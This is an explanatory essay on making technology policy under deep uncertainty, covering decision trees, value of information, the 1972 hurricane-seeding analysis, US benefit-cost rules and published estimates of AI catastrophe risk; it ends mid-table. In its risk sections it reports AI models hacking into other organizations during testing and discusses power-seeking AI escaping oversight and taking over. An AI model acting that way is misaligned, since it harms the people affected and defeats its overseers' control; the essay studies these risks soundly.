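# Policy decisions about transformative technologies under deep uncertainty: decision trees, scenarios, robust decision making and precautionary principles

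## Policy choices about technologies whose effects are unknown

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to allow, restrict or delay a technology before anyone knows what it will do. The decision is hardest for transformative technologies, which could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual examples are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology. Both could bring large benefits, but some specialists believe that both also carry catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of harm on the scale of tens of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have developed several methods for making such decisions, including decision trees, precautionary principles, scenario planning and robust decision making. Two analysts who start from the same facts but use different methods can arrive at different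 policies, often because the methods treat unknown probabilities differently.

A regulator who consulted experts before ruling on AI would hear very different views. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts estimated that, on present trends, there was at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of the 24 areas of AI risk they considered. Yet a University College London team that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI concluded that the existential threat was not their main concern (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

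Some of this conflict comes only from differences in wording. The panel of 272 counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can do that much damage. The London team asked what worried people most, so a researcher who thinks extinction has a one-in-ten chance but worries more about disinformation would count as unworried about extinction. Real disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that human judgments of the extinction risk diverge widely. A 2026 international review of AI safety found similar disagreement about the chance of losing control of AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

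### Acts, states, outcomes and expected value

In decision theory, the regulator's *acts* are the policies she could adopt. The *states of the world* are the facts outside her control that determine how each policy turns out, such as whether the technology is dangerous. Each combination of an act and a state produces an *outcome*, to which she assigns a number for how good or bad it is. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

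The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(act) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A one-euro bet on a single number in European roulette, for example, wins 35 euros with probability 1/37 and loses the euro with probability 36/37. Its expected value is 35/37 − 36/37 = −1/37 euros, a loss of a little under three cents. This is the gambler's average loss per bet over a long run of spins, rather than the result of any one spin, and a casino can plan its budget around it.

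### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probability of an outcome and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. A casino faces risk because it can calculate probabilities from the construction of a roulette wheel. So does an insurer, which can estimate from records roughly how many houses in a hundred thousand will burn down next year, though not which ones. Knight thought the difference depended on whether one can group similar instances and count how they came out. A decision-maker facing uncertainty usually cannot do this because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

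John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. He added that people have to act despite uncertainty, so they behave as if they had a proper sum of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. He meant this as a criticism of the economics of his day, but it also describes fairly well a regulator who invents a probability because a form requires one.

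Later writers split Knight's second category in two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a decision-maker faces *risk* when she knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, *uncertainty* when she knows the possible outcomes but has no meaningful or precise probabilities, and *ignorance* when she does not know all the possible outcomes. Forecasters can mistake ignorance for risk or uncertainty, as happened with the Channel Tunnel. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that most studies forecasting the tunnel's passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted traffic. More careful probabilities for the outcomes the forecasters considered would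 have helped little, because those outcomes did not include what happened.

These categories differ by degree, and Marchau and colleagues set out a finer scale, with four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At the first level, a planner admits some doubt but can safely rely on past data, as with mail delivery. At the second, she can assign probabilities to what might happen, as when choosing a supermarket queue; Knight called this risk. At the third, she can describe a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is, so she takes a precaution, such as leaving an umbrella in the car. At the fourth, she either faces a great many plausible futures or knows only that she does not know what is coming. The field calls this fourth level deep uncertainty.

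### Deep uncertainty

The standard definition comes from three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute. Under deep uncertainty, write Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

1. the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future act on one another, and so how a policy leads to its results;
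2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The words "or cannot agree" considerably broaden the idea of deep uncertainty beyond Knight's distinction, which concerned what a single person can measure. Even if every expert feels sure of an answer, a regulator is deeply uncertain when the answers conflict and she has no accepted way to choose among them.

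The third item extends deep uncertainty to disagreements about values. Suppose two ministers accept the same model of a new technology and the same probabilities. One gives full weight to the deaths it might cause among people not yet born, while the other cares mostly about living patients it might cure. Their decision is deeply uncertain under the RAND definition, even though they agree on every fact. Some decision theorists doubt that deep uncertainty about probabilities is coherent, because any choice between policies seems to commit the chooser to some probability, whether or not she states it.

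Lempert and colleagues had a practical reason for the definition. They were trying to plan decades ahead, and they thought that well-publicized failures of prediction, such as the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* study and the general surprise at the peaceful end of the Cold War, had put people off systematic thinking about the long term. A policy tuned to one best-guess forecast may fail when something else happens, and this applies to policies about technologies whose effects will take decades to unfold.

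### Why ordinary risk assessment struggles

An ordinary risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Regulators routinely use this approach for bridges, food additives and medicines, where it works well. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that neither estimate is easy to make with confidence for many of the newer risks from AI.

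The risks of AI are hard to estimate partly because there is no track record. An engineer who assesses a bridge can draw on data from thousands of earlier bridges, including some that collapsed. Nobody has a set of past societies that introduced smarter-than-human machines, so Knight's group of instances does not exist. Laboratory tests only partly fill this gap, because an AI system's behavior in a controlled test does not always predict its behavior in use. Real incidents are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into other organizations during testing, days after its competitor OpenAI had reported a similar break-in by its own models. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that the episodes seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears about AI, but that some observers noted that people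 had switched off some of the guardrails. Experts who are alarmed about AI and experts who are not can both cite these cases as support. The break-ins show that such systems can get out of a test, but not how often a catastrophe would follow.

Rapid change makes this worse. Marchau and colleagues observe that people can treat the past as a fair guide to the future when change is slow and the parts of a system are not too tightly connected. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He may well be wrong, but a regulator who commissions a two-year study of today's systems will still receive a report on systems that most users have already replaced. Meanwhile, the technology spreads. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,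 the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Régis and colleagues call the regulator's position an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting on thin evidence, which may restrict something harmless, and waiting for conclusive data that may come too late. With asbestos, regulators often disregarded the risk of lung disease because scientific proof was lacking, and by the time the proof arrived it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

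Regulators could at least change course on asbestos. Most regulation depends on this kind of correction. An agency approves a product, watches what happens and orders a recall if people get hurt. Some of the harms that experts fear from transformative technologies would make correction impossible. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Irreversible losses also make averages less useful for decisions. An insurer can rely on averages because a bad year for one policyholder is an ordinary year for the rest, and a gambler who loses one spin can play the next. Knight thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a measurable gamble as wholly isolated from their other gambles, except when a decision puts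 their whole fortune, or life, at stake. A government that might lose everything on one technology faces that kind of decision.

The last difficulty is that more research cannot settle all of the dispute, even in principle. No experiment can determine how many years of delayed medical progress would be worth accepting to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. People disagree about this now, and Marchau and colleagues add that preferences change over time and that new parties with their own preferences join the decision. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, experts who base their advice on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. This might happen when two sides who differ about what matters spend their time attacking each other's forecasts.

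### An example with two states and three policies

A small invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A regulator must decide about a new technology that is either *benign* or *hazardous*, and she does not know which. She can release it to everyone at once, release it in stages with monitoring, or impose a moratorium. The numbers below, also invented, measure benefit or harm to society in arbitrary units, where zero represents a world that never uses the technology.

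| Policy | Technology is benign | Technology is hazardous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release | 100 | −1000 |
| Staged release with monitoring | 70 | −60 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator releases a benign technology, society gets the full benefit of 100 at once. If she releases a hazardous one, the harm is ten times as large as that benefit and comes too fast for anyone to stop it. Staged release of a benign technology yields 70 because some people get it later, some uses have to wait and monitoring costs money. If the technology is hazardous, staged release does some damage before the monitors notice and the regulator halts the program, which limits the loss to 60. Under a moratorium nobody uses the technology, so the result is zero in both columns.

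The technology is hazardous with probability *p* and benign with probability 1 − *p*. Most obviously, the regulator does not know *p*, but the table also rests on several *baseline assumptions* that the analysis does not test. The −60 assumes that the hazard shows itself early and that stopping the program then works. Someone who fears an irreversible loss of control at the first stage would write a number much closer to −1000. The zeros assume that the moratorium holds and that no other country releases the technology in the meantime. The −1000 treats catastrophe as a finite loss on the same scale as the benefits, which not everyone will accept. The table's two columns describe uncertainty but leave out ignorance, the possibility of a state that nobody has thought of.

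With these numbers, the best policy depends on whether the technology is benign or hazardous. If it is benign, release is best, at 100 against 70 for staged release and 0 for the moratorium. If it is hazardous, the moratorium is best, at 0 against −60 for staged release and −1000 for release. Staged release is second in both cases. If one policy were best in both, the regulator could choose it without considering *p*.

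An analyst using a decision tree assigns a value to *p* and picks the policy with the highest expected value. A follower of a precautionary principle gives the hazardous column special weight, or ignores *p* under a rule such as maximin or minimax regret. A scenario planner turns the columns into detailed stories and tests each policy in them. An analyst using robust decision making replaces the two columns with thousands and looks for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. A regulator who wants to keep her options open asks what she could learn about the true state before committing to a policy.

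## Decision trees and what they need as input

A decision tree shows the choices and chance events in a problem in the order they occur. A square (a *decision node*) marks a point where the decision-maker chooses, and each line leaving it is one of her options. A circle (a *chance node*) marks a point where something outside her control happens, and each line leaving it is a possible event, labelled with its probability. Every path ends in an outcome, to which the analyst assigns a value.

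The regulator's tree for the invented technology has one square with three branches: release, staged release and moratorium. Each branch runs to a circle, where the technology turns out to be benign or hazardous, and the six numbers in the table sit at the ends. The analyst solves a tree of any size backwards:

1. At each of the circles nearest the ends, work out the expected value of its branches.
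2. At the squares just before them, keep the option with the highest value and cross out the others.
3. Move one step toward the start and repeat, until the first square has a value.

The calculation works backward from the end of the tree because the value of an early choice depends on what the decision-maker would do later. It also assumes that she will follow through. A plan to halt a program at the first sign of trouble is worth less than its calculated value if ministers would let the program run.

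### Break-even probabilities

With the probability of hazard left as *p*, the three circles have these expected values:

- release: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p
- staged release: 70(1 − p) − 60p = 70 − 130p
- moratorium: 0

Two policies are equally good at their *break-even probability*. For release and staged release, 100 − 1100p = 70 − 130p, so p is about 3.1%. For staged release and the moratorium, 70 − 130p = 0, so p is about 53.8%. Release is best below 3.1%, staged release between 3.1% and 53.8%, and the moratorium above 53.8%.

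| Policy | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 89 | 45 | −120 | −560 |
| Staged release | 68.7 | 63.5 | 44 | −8 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finding these thresholds does not require an estimate of *p*. The regulator only has to judge which of three ranges *p* falls in, which is much easier than estimating its exact value. Two advisers who put the chance of hazard at 5% and 50% should both recommend staged release, despite the tenfold difference. An adviser who puts it at 2% should recommend a different policy, even though that estimate is close to 5%. An analyst who works out the thresholds first can tell which disagreements about probability matter to the decision.

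### What information is worth

Analysts can also use a decision tree to estimate how much it is worth to learn more before deciding. Masinter (2020), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, defines the *value of information* as the difference between the expected value of a decision made with the information and that of the same decision made without it. Masinter suggests that American agencies could use this measure to decide how much environmental study to do before they act, since study costs money and only sometimes improves a decision.

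Suppose the regulator believes that *p* is 5%. Without further information she chooses staged release, which has an expected value of 63.5. Now suppose she could learn for certain, before choosing, whether the technology is benign or hazardous. With probability 95% she would learn that it is benign and release it, for a value of 100. With probability 5% she would learn that it is hazardous and impose the moratorium, for a value of 0. Her expected value before learning the answer is 95, so perfect knowledge adds 31.5. No study of this question can be worth more than that to her. For any *p* at which staged release is the best choice without further information, perfect knowledge adds 30 + 30*p*, which stays between about 31 and 46.

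Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one raises an alarm for 80% of hazardous technologies and also, falsely, for 10% of benign ones. Bayes's rule gives the probability of hazard after each result, and it is easiest to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 10,000 technologies like this one, of which 500 are hazardous and 9,500 benign. The test raises an alarm for 400 of the hazardous ones and 950 of the benign ones. Of the 1,350 alarms, then, 400 are real:

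P(hazardous | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 29.6%

The other 8,650 technologies pass, and 100 of them (about 1.2%) are hazardous. The regulator can now solve the last part of the tree once for each result.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of hazard after it | Release | Staged release | Moratorium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 13.5% | 29.6% | −225.9 | 31.5 | 0 |
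| Clear | 86.5% | 1.2% | 87.3 | 68.5 | 0 |

After an alarm she chooses staged release, and after a clear result she releases the technology to everyone. Her expected value with the test is therefore 0.135 × 31.5 + 0.865 × 87.3, or 79.75, compared with 63.5 without it. She should run the test if its price plus the benefits society loses while waiting for the result come to less than the difference, 16.25.

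All of the test's value comes from the clear result, because an alarm leaves her with the staged release she would have chosen anyway. Information has value in a decision tree only if some result would change the choice. If the test caught 40% of hazards instead of 80%, a clear result would leave the chance of hazard at 3.4%, just above the threshold of 3.1%. She would then choose staged release whatever the result, so the test would have no value, even though she would still learn something about the technology.

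### The decision to seed hurricanes

One of the best-known public uses of a decision tree concerned hurricane seeding, which might have made storms either milder or worse. In the 1960s, scientists working for the American government tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into the clouds around the eye. The silver iodide was supposed to turn very cold water into ice and so spread the storm's energy over a wider ring. In 1969 they seeded Hurricane Debbie. Time's *Weather* reports that the wall of the eye expanded and the wind speeds fell. They fell by 31% on one day of seeding and 15% on another. But hurricanes also strengthen and weaken by themselves, so the seeding may not have caused these falls. Government policy forbade seeding a storm close to a populated coast.

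The usual scientific response would have been to run more trials. Cloud-seeding experimenters commonly flew about half of their missions without seeding, for comparison. Tribus, then an assistant secretary in the Department of Commerce, accepted in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that such statistics were valid but objected to using this approach regardless of cost. He thought decision analysis was more useful because it takes costs into account. The department's weather agency commissioned an analysis from the Stanford Research Institute, and Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published it in *Science* in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*.

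The basic tree begins with a square representing the choice of whether to seed the hurricane. Each option leads to a circle with five branches, each representing a different change in the storm's maximum sustained wind in the twelve hours before landfall. The analysts considered a hurricane that would cause $100 million in property damage if its winds stayed the same. Damage rises much faster than wind speed, so it differs greatly between branches.

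| Change in wind | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| +32% | 335.8 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| +16% | 191.1 | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.392 | 0.480 |
| −16% | 46.7 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 0.172 | 0.054 |

The probabilities for seeded storms combined the Debbie results with the judgment of meteorologists. After Debbie, the analysts assigned a 49% probability that seeding weakens hurricanes on average, 49% that it does nothing, and 2% that it strengthens them. By Bayes's rule, these figures implied probabilities of 15%, 75% and 10% before the experiment, so two days of flights over one storm had more than tripled the probability that seeding weakens hurricanes.

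The expected loss is $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, including $250,000 for the operation. Seeding therefore reduces the expected loss by nearly 19%. The comparison hardly depends on attitudes to risk, because the seeded storm is less likely to reach each of the higher damage figures.

The analysts then considered who would be blamed. People regard damage from an unseeded hurricane as an act of nature, but if officials seed a storm and it grows stronger before landfall, people will hold them responsible, and nobody can establish whether it would have grown stronger anyway. Howard and colleagues called this the government's responsibility cost and entered it in the tree as extra damage on the seeding side: 50% more if the wind rose by 32%, 30% more if it rose by 16%, and 5% more if it did not change. This raises the expected loss from seeding to about $111 million,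 which is still lower than the expected loss without seeding, but by less than 5%.

The result depends heavily on the three surcharges, which no meteorologist could check. If the analysts had set each of them a third higher, the tree would have come out against seeding, even with the same facts about hurricanes. One can also question whether the calculation should include blame, since officials bear it while everybody else bears the storm damage. Howard and colleagues recommended that the government allow seeding in emergencies. They argued that officials would still be responsible if they refused, because a ban was also a decision and left people exposed to a higher chance of severe damage.

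Hugh Willoughby and colleagues concluded in a 1985 history of the seeding program that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and that unseeded storms often go through the same changes that scientists had seen in Debbie. The decision tree included a 49% probability that seeding has no effect. In that case, seeding brings only the cost of the flights and the blame, which come to about $24 million a storm by the study's own surcharges. The later findings don't make the 1972 recommendation a mistake on the evidence of 1972, but they suggest how valuable better knowledge would have been.

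### Benefit-cost analysis and Circular A-4

Few regulators draw decision trees, but American agencies do similar arithmetic whenever they write a large rule. In a *benefit-cost analysis*, an agency estimates the rule's effects, puts a money value on as many as it can, and checks whether the benefits exceed the costs. Uncertain effects enter as expected values, so the analysis amounts to a solved decision tree. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, distinguishes benefit-cost analysis from cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the agency takes a target as given, such as a certain cut in emissions, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it.

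President Reagan introduced the requirement in 1981. In 1993, President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, under which the benefits of a regulation should justify its costs. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) confirms that Clinton's order remains in effect. The full analysis is compulsory for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, according to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, and for some others. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the analyses. OMB's instructions for doing them are in Circular A-4.

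The September 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force in 2026. OMB thoroughly revised the circular in November 2023, but on January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so by memorandum on February 12. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, also describes a return to the 2003 version.

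Whether the 2003 or 2023 version of Circular A-4 applies can decide whether a rule passes. Analysts *discount* future effects, so a dollar of harm counts for less the later it occurs. Cordes gives the 2003 default rate as 7% a year, with lower rates such as 3% acceptable in some cases. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* gives the 2023 default as 2%. A million dollars of harm fifty years from now counts as about $34,000 today at 7% and about $372,000 at 2%. The 2003 version directs agencies to focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, while the 2023 version recommended a global point of view. If a technology's worst effects might arrive decades from now and cross borders, both differences make the harm look smaller under the 2003 version.

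According to OMB's announcement, the 2003 circular calls for a formal probability analysis of any rule with an impact of more than a billion dollars. It gives much less guidance for cases where nobody can supply the probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls that guidance vague, and says decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes either. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory analysis that tried to calculate the value of preventing bioterrorism, mitigating pandemics or regulating hostile AI. Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular so that agencies would quantify such risks anyway, and would add a written argument when the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss.

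Agencies can also leave an entry blank, which has the same effect as writing zero in this arithmetic. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to put a money value on the health benefits of a rule limiting emissions from gas turbines. Fraas and colleagues report that it cited uncertainty, after estimating such benefits for some thirty years. Officials also said that ending greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that this figure includes none of the limits' benefits, and that repealing them could cost billions by one of the agency's own calculations.

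An October 2025 OMB memorandum lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom", according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). Two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, object that the required analysis "ignores the distributional and fiscal goals" of rules that move money between people, in an argument excerpted in Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026).

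Political views of benefit-cost analysis have changed with its inputs. According to The Regulatory Review, early opponents thought the method was bound to be biased against regulation. After economists got better at measuring gains in health and the environment, people came to see it as a tool that supported stricter rules.

### What a tree takes as given

Solving a decision tree is mechanical, so two competent analysts with the same tree will get the same answer. Analysts disagree about what to put in the tree.

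They may disagree about which branches to include. A missing branch gets a probability of zero without anyone having argued for it. The basic hurricane tree followed changes in wind speed, so it had no branch for a seeded storm that turned toward a different city. Phillips-Robins notes that some of the climate models behind the government's estimates of damage from carbon dioxide leave out extreme warming. The problem is worse for advanced AI. Researchers have tried to map an AI takeover with *event trees*, which trace the possible consequences of a first event, and *fault trees*, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that either may be too simple by itself, because such a catastrophe would involve interacting technical, economic and political events as well as the failure of single components.

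The values matter just as much. A regulator who doubts that the monitors would notice a hazard in time might replace the −60 with −600. Staged release is then worth 70 − 670p, and the range of probabilities in which it is best shrinks from 3.1–53.8% to 7.0–10.4%. At a probability of 20%, this regulator chooses the moratorium, while one who trusts the monitors chooses staged release, even though they agree on how likely the hazard is. If the loss under staged release is greater than 700, staged release is not the best choice at any probability.

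The moratorium's value of zero can be challenged in the same way. Suppose another country would go ahead anyway, and a hazardous technology would then do half as much damage at home as a domestic release. The value in the moratorium's hazardous column becomes −500, and the moratorium is no longer the best policy at any value of *p*. Many arguments that seem to be about how dangerous a technology is may instead be about this value.

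An analyst can also go wrong by leaving out an option. Without staged release as an option, the regulator would have compared release with a moratorium and found a break-even probability of 9.1%. Because the estimated probability was 5%, it would have released the technology to everyone, for an expected value of 45. Staged release has an expected value of 63.5 at the same probability, and refining the probabilities would not have recovered the difference of 18.5.

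To act on the thresholds, the regulator still has to judge which side of them she is on. How much she should pay for a test also depends on *p*, and on the test's error rates. Measuring the share of hazardous technologies that the test catches would require a set of technologies already known to be hazardous, and no such set exists for the kind that could cause a catastrophe.

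## Where estimates of catastrophic risk come from

The regulator in the invented example has to judge whether *p*, the probability of hazard, is below 3.1% (release), above 53.8% (moratorium) or in between (staged release). For advanced AI and engineered viruses, analysts have tried to estimate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster, polling experts, counting laboratory accidents and reading companies' safety reports. Published calculations fall in all three ranges.

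### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a probability, but the separate steps that would lead to one may be easier to judge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this approach to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Here this means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

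| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
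| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. The second step might fail if companies get most of what they want from collections of specialized programs that do not plan. The fourth might fail if smaller accidents come first and people respond to them. Carlsmith gives the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the regulator would choose staged release at either figure.

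Small changes in the probability of each step matter more than this suggests. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and six at 60% each give 4.7%. Few people could justify choosing 60% over 50% for a question like the third one, yet raising every step by ten percentage points triples the result and changes the regulator's decision from release to staged release. The decision changes at about 56% per step.

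Carlsmith also lists ways a long chain of steps can mislead. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps drives the answer down. They may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so underestimate the later ones. As a partial check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with fewer steps. A catastrophe can also happen without one of the steps, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. If the individual probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But Carlsmith also suspects the estimate may be too high, because the whole story seems "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people Carlsmith discusses it with already worry about it.

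Some forecasters replace each single number with a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. A regulator who maximizes expected value should be careful with this result, even if it describes the uncertainty fairly. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. The risk is then probably below 3%, but her overall probability of catastrophe is 5.4%. She should use that average in her decision tree, and therefore choose staged release.

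### Counting the ways to survive

A skeptic can attack any chain of steps to disaster by calling one of the steps speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask how humanity would survive. They consider four ways:

1. *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
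3. *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Destruction requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary forecasters. The last column of the table adds the policy each forecaster's answer would support in the invented example.

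| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity destroyed | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | Release |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | Staged release |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | Staged release |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | Staged release |
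| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | Moratorium |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's position is unreasonable because every layer has serious problems. A lasting ban would need the whole world to agree while each country had a reason to defect. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail, and it would have to work for a very long time. A 0.1% annual risk of disaster becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years if the years are independent. They conclude that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. To stay at or below that figure, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving it in the remaining cases.

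The two methods give different answers even when a forecaster has no opinion and assigns 50% to every question. Six steps then give 1.6%, and four layers give 6.25%. In the example, the first figure supports release and the second supports staged release, although they differ only because of how many questions the analyst chose to ask. The methods also measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a loss of human autonomy, as destruction.

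Several philosophers have criticized the survival stories. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the case against the third layer is weak. Nation-states want power and have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. To conclude that power-seeking AI systems would do so, one would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, a system's best option is to seize power at humanity's expense. Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict need not end in destruction, but reply that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, which might not be true of people and much more capable machines. They add that their argument needs only a moderate chance of failure at this layer. That seems right for a 5% estimate, but a moderate chance would not support the pessimist's 90%.

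Dung points out that the list may be incomplete. For instance, humanity might survive because many powerful AI systems, some of them hostile, keep one another in check, and a forecaster who never thought of this will overestimate the danger. Adding a fifth category called "everything else" does not help much, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they have not imagined. Dung suggests treating the survival method as an upper bound and a chain of steps such as Carlsmith's as a lower bound. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is already above the moderate optimist's 6.25%, although it covers a much shorter period.

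Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A list of the usual excuses may miss a few, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for an unlisted reason. The analogy assumes a lot, because we have no comparable experience of societies living alongside superhuman machines. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) shows how much unlisted ways to survive could change the estimate. Adding one with a 50% chance of working halves the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. Adding four cuts it to 0.4%, which would put the regulator well inside the range for release.

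But Grossi also thinks that the layers depend on one another, which would raise the estimate. The best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI, which works only if people have learned to align it. If alignment has failed, much of oversight has failed too. Grossi therefore lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. The original formula is still correct, because it uses the probability for each layer given that the earlier ones have failed. But somebody who enters 50% for every layer has probably not thought about what those failures would imply.

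### Tournaments and surveys

Since breaking up the question leaves so much to judgment, another approach is to ask people whose judgment is good. The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists in AI and other risks, along with "superforecasters" who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events, estimated the chance of various disasters. They then spent months trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024) reports the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

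| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
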